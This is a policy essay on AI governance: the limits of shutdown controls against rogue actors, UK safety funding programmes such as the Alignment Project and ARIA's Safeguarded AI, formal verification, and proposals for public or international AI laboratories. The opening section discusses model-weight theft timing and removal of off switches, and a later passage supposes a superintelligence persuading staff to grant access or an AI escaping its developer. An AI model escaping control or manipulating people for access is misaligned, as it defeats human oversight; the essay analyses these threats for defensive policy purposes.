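
### When a rogue actor can remove the controls

Shutdown controls mainly protect against accidents by developers who want to stay in control. A rogue actor with its own hardware and a model's weights can delete any shutdown software or never install it. Training an AI to defer to people doesn't stop a rogue actor either. In the off-switch game, the AI defers to whoever holds the switch, so an AI that deferred perfectly would help a rogue actor avoid accidents while carrying out that actor's harmful plans.

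A rogue actor that rents its hardware is easier to stop because the cloud company can cut off its access. But the company has to know what the customer is doing, which is difficult if the customer uses false names or divides the work among several providers. A group that owns licensed chips would have to defeat their security features, which might be too hard for a criminal gang but probably not for a government.

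A developer has very little time to stop the theft of a model. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 13 minutes. OpenAI needed nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A developer that took that long to notice a theft could shut down only its own copies, and doing so might harm customers who were using the model to defend themselves. Limiting outgoing data from the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits per second would make the copying take about nine days, so somebody might interrupt it.

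Some rogue actors would probably keep an off switch for their own protection. A government that breaks a treaty to build a superintelligence would want to control it, so it would have a reason to use any shutdown method that works and doesn't slow development much. Publishing such methods could reduce the danger from developers the law can't reach. But those developers would still decide when to shut their systems down, and a government rushing to finish before its rivals found out would be reluctant to stop.

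## Public money for safe and beneficial AI, compared with military spending

A government can pay for protective technology whether or not rogue actors cooperate. McGinnis proposed grants for friendly AI as an alternative to a ban, and Britain now has two programmes of roughly the kind he wanted: the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI, which is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research. Both programmes are tiny compared with military and commercial spending on AI, so this approach depends heavily on whether modest sums can buy protection against people who ignore the rules.

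### The order in which technologies arrive

The theory behind such programmes is differential technology development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it would be extremely hard to design a ban that no one could evade, at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. But he believed people could still influence which technologies were developed first.

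Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which divides protective technologies into three groups. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less dangerous, as alignment research might do for AI. Defensive technologies limit the harm it can do to others. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

Defensive technologies are the most useful against rogue actors because they don't depend on those actors' cooperation. A hospital can install secure software itself, whereas a dangerous AI becomes safer only if the person building it chooses to make it so.

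### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project funds research on making AI follow human intent and stay under human control. By February 2026 its total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project.

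More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely practical use and the team's ability. They helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one application in 13, won grants.

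Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. At that average, funding the whole shortlist would have cost another £18 million. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the number of applications suggests that a shortage of researchers was not the only limit on the field.

The projects range from economics to AI design. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to control AI systems with rules and incentives, including what a system should remember or forget. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is designing an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, which is a potential conflict of interest.

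The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results. The British government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Long research projects are hard to plan when funding comes in single rounds.

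### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could be useful under mathematical safety guarantees. Developers would deploy such AI only through a "gatekeeper", software that checks a proof that the AI's proposed action meets agreed safety limits. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit for the machine-learning part of this work.

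ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for. He also thought ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants.

His successor, Ammann, gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also concluded that it could no longer assume developers would keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A rogue actor with an open-weight model can run it without a gatekeeper. The programme therefore turned from making AI safe to making other systems harder to attack.

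It relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A proof can cover every possible input at once, while ordinary testing covers only some of them. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

Writing such proofs has been slow work for specialists. AI may speed it up without anyone having to trust the AI, because a small, separate program can check the finished proof. People still have to make sure the specification is right. If engineers forget to require that a firewall block a certain kind of message, a valid proof won't reveal the mistake.

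The money now goes to tools for producing proofs and to using them on real software. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory and set aside £14.2 million for the software platform (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025)). It has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

Teams can apply for further cybersecurity grants at any time, and ARIA reviews the proposals every three months. Each team gets £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" tries to break what they build. This check is stricter than those in most research grants because it gives a clear pass or fail result.

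Most of the programme's work is still planned rather than finished. One team interviewed over 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The cybersecurity projects are too new to have produced much. Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends, which would make it hard to judge by 2027 whether the money was well spent.

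### How the sums compare

The British government promised much more in its October 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, lists at least £415 million for AI security: £165 million for protection against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber-defence projects and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The same Budget gave the Army £400 million for drones, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

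Other governments spend less on comparable work, where figures exist. The AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and its American counterpart $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In 2024, Canada gave its institute C$50 million for five years. The European Commission was investing about €1 billion a year in AI in 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, but that covered AI of every kind. China publishes no comparable figures for safety research or military AI.

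The US Defense Department's budget request for the 2026 financial year was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Private spending is larger. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026.

| Spending | Amount | Period | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
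| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Alignment research, partly with private money |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Formal verification and its uses |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | As reported in 2026 | Testing and research |
| Its US counterpart | $10 million a year | As reported in 2026 | Testing and related work |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Safety research |
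| European Commission | About €1 billion a year | 2023 | AI of every kind |
| UK AI security package | At least £415 million | October 2026 Budget | Biosecurity, cyber defence and testing |
| UK Army drones | £400 million | October 2026 Budget | Equipment, with or without AI |
| US military autonomy | $13.4 billion | Request for 2026 financial year | Mostly vehicles without crews |
| Four US companies | About $725 billion | Plans for 2026 | All capital spending, largely data centres |

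These figures measure different things. A drone budget pays for airframes and batteries as well as software, and the companies' data centres also run services unrelated to frontier AI. Some amounts are annual, while others cover several years. The AI Security Institute is also one of the Alignment Project's funders, so adding those two rows might count some money twice.

The gap is too large for better definitions to close. At $725 billion a year, the four companies would spend an amount equal to the Alignment Project's entire funding in under half an hour. But research costs much less than data centres, and one proof can protect millions of devices. A fairer test is whether good projects go unfunded. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment under-resourced when the Alignment Project was launching, and told DIGIT that progress was "not happening fast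 enough" compared with AI development.

### Money that is both civilian and military

Many public programmes pay for military and civilian AI from the same budget. A £180 million British scheme, for example, buys new technology from small AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) names its first two winners. Arondite gets £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers, and Doubleword gets £2 million to make AI cheaper for the government to run. The Chancellor, John Healey, said that every pound spent on defence "must work twice", once for the armed forces and once for British business.

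The scheme is part of Sovereign AI, a larger programme that also invests in start-ups and lends them computing power. The first companies to receive computing power worked on subjects ranging from biology to national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*. Nobody could neatly divide the programme's budget into beneficial and military spending, because a cheaper way to run a model would help both hospitals and armies.

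Military money has also paid for protective technology. Safeguarded AI builds on a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that used formal verification to secure vehicles against hackers. Testers attacked verified software on several real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now heads ARIA. Simply moving money from military to civilian budgets could therefore cut some of the research that differential technology development is meant to encourage.

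Public money can also go to companies developing more powerful AI. ARIA awarded nearly £9 million to an American company, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to develop energy-efficient AI (Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*). The grant wasn't for safety, and although efficient hardware has benefits, it would also make a secret data centre harder to find by its electricity use. In response to criticism of its foreign awards, ARIA said that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in Britain.

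This funding does not remove military demand for AI. The British government increased its safety budget and its drone budget on the same day, and it plans to spend £298 billion on the armed forces over four years. Even if it moved all its military AI spending to safety research, other armies would still want autonomous weapons. The US and China have so far reached only an unwritten understanding that humans should be involved in major military operations. Funding protection can be justified even if armies keep pursuing AI, but grants cannot replace limits on what armies may do with it.

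### Protection against people who ignore the rules

AI models discovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline while securing them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Nobody had reported a successful attack when Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* appeared. The defenders seem to have acted in time, but they had to shut down services that people were using.

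Proving the most important software secure in advance would avoid such emergencies. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA compares the task to the effort before 2000 to fix programs that stored years as two digits. A program with no exploitable flaws is equally safe from a criminal gang, a foreign army and an AI that has escaped its developer.

Attackers have an advantage, however, because they can choose the weakest point. Suppose a hospital's system has 100 components, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would let an intruder in. The chance that at least one does is

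1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If engineers prove half the components free of such flaws, the chance falls only to 64%. If they prove 90, it falls to 18%. Hardening a random half of the world's software would therefore help less than one might expect. It makes more sense to start with components that many systems share, as the Android project does, and to isolate the rest so that an intruder can't move between them.

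Biosecurity offers similar protection against biological weapons. Of Britain's £165 million, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million worth of access to their models. A system that spots outbreaks early would work whether the germ came from a secret programme like Biopreparat, a laboratory accident or an animal, so it would be useful even if nobody ever attacked.

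### MIRI's reply

MIRI's researchers reply that some technologies favour attackers and that defences may come too late. Biology is the clearest example. An attacker needs to release a contagious pathogen only once, while defenders have to identify it, develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by past standards.

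The reply is weaker for software. Defenders can often use the best models before attackers can, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Open-weight models take about half a year to catch up with a new leading model, which is enough time for ARIA's teams to complete three of their eight-week work cycles. But many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates, and a proof doesn't protect them until someone installs the verified version.

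Superintelligence is the hardest threat to defend against. Nobody knows what such a system would attack, so nobody can fully specify what to protect. Secure software would not stop it from persuading an employee to give it access. Defences might still slow down an AI that was only somewhat more capable than people, and make its first attempts easier to notice. But public spending on defences can't replace a halt as protection against superintelligence, the danger that most concerns MIRI.

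ARIA's plans also depend on AI staying manageable for a while. Ammann writes that the programme doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but that its success still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists people's ability to steer frontier models through 2030 as an open question. If they can't, the agents that write the proofs may become unreliable when the defences are most needed.

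### Whether safety research speeds up dangerous AI

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research. It then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which brought in money for larger models.

Both British programmes carry this risk. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are using an Alignment Project grant to make training more predictable, which could help developers steer it towards safer results. The AI Security Institute says they will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. ARIA acknowledges the overlap more directly. It will publish its verification tools for anyone to use, and Dalrymple said frontier companies could train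 models on them to improve their formal reasoning. He called this "a win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful.

Public funding for safe and beneficial AI improves safety if it speeds up protection more than it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI would arrive in 10 years and adequate protection in 12. A programme that brought protection forward by three years and the danger by one would make both arrive in nine years, closing the two-year gap. If it brought both forward by two years, the gap would remain and everyone would have less time to prepare. Funders can't measure these effects in advance, but they can prefer projects whose results help defenders much more than developers.

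The British programmes are small, which limits both the damage and the benefit. ARIA dropped its machine-learning project because it expected companies to develop the same abilities anyway, so a few grants are unlikely to advance frontier AI much. The objection is more serious for large public programmes that would build frontier models themselves.

Published safety research may also reach rogue actors, which is partly an advantage. In the earlier illustration, superintelligence built by an evader would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time, and a ban would lower the risk as long as evaders had less than a 25% chance of building it. If they adopted public safety methods that halved the 40% figure, that threshold would rise to 50%. Alignment research could thus make a leaky ban less dangerous, provided it didn't also help evaders build superintelligence.

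### A public laboratory for AI

Some people want governments to build AI as well as fund research on it. In 2023, Schneier and Sanders argued for an American "public option", a programme to develop models that anyone could reuse, because they thought AI was too important to leave to a few companies. Elected politicians would oversee the programme, which could address problems that companies neglect, such as privacy and carbon emissions. Schneier also argues on his blog, Schneier on Security, that buying models from companies would not be enough, because the public would not know in detail how the companies trained them.

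They accept that ethical scrutiny, political constraints and a lack of competition might make public AI slower or worse, but consider wider access worth these drawbacks. They put the cost of a competitive training run at over $100 million, but costs have since grown. The 160,000 H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days would cost about $5.4 billion at their release price, or about 70 times the budget of Safeguarded AI. A public laboratory could build smaller models for far less, though these would not give the government control of the most advanced AI.

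A public option would also do nothing to restrain rogue actors. If it released its models openly, as Schneier and Sanders' idea of an open platform suggests, it could give them a better model to build on. That may be acceptable for a model with modest capabilities, but it is a poor plan for one that could help someone make a weapon.

Others propose an international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made the comparison in February 2025 when she announced a €20 billion fund for very large data centres. The plan is mainly meant to make Europe more competitive by giving its researchers and companies more computing power.

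*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that many countries jointly run one secure laboratory and forbid development of the most advanced AI everywhere else. The laboratory could take its time because it would have no legal competitor. But the plan includes a worldwide ban, so it would face the same detection and enforcement problems as any other ban. The member governments would also have to agree on who controlled the AI it produced. Miotti later founded ControlAI, which drafted the British ban bill.

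Without the ban, an international laboratory would be one more competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. CERN is also a partly misleading example, because its physicists publish their findings and share their data, whereas a frontier laboratory would have to guard its model weights against theft by its own members' spies.

A joint laboratory could instead work only on safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, discusses two drawbacks of this option: the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, and those companies might refuse to share their models with it. Britain has partly solved the second problem without an international laboratory, since AI Security Institute staff already have priority access to leading models. Expanding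 that institute and letting researchers from other countries work there would probably cost less than building a new laboratory, and could begin sooner.
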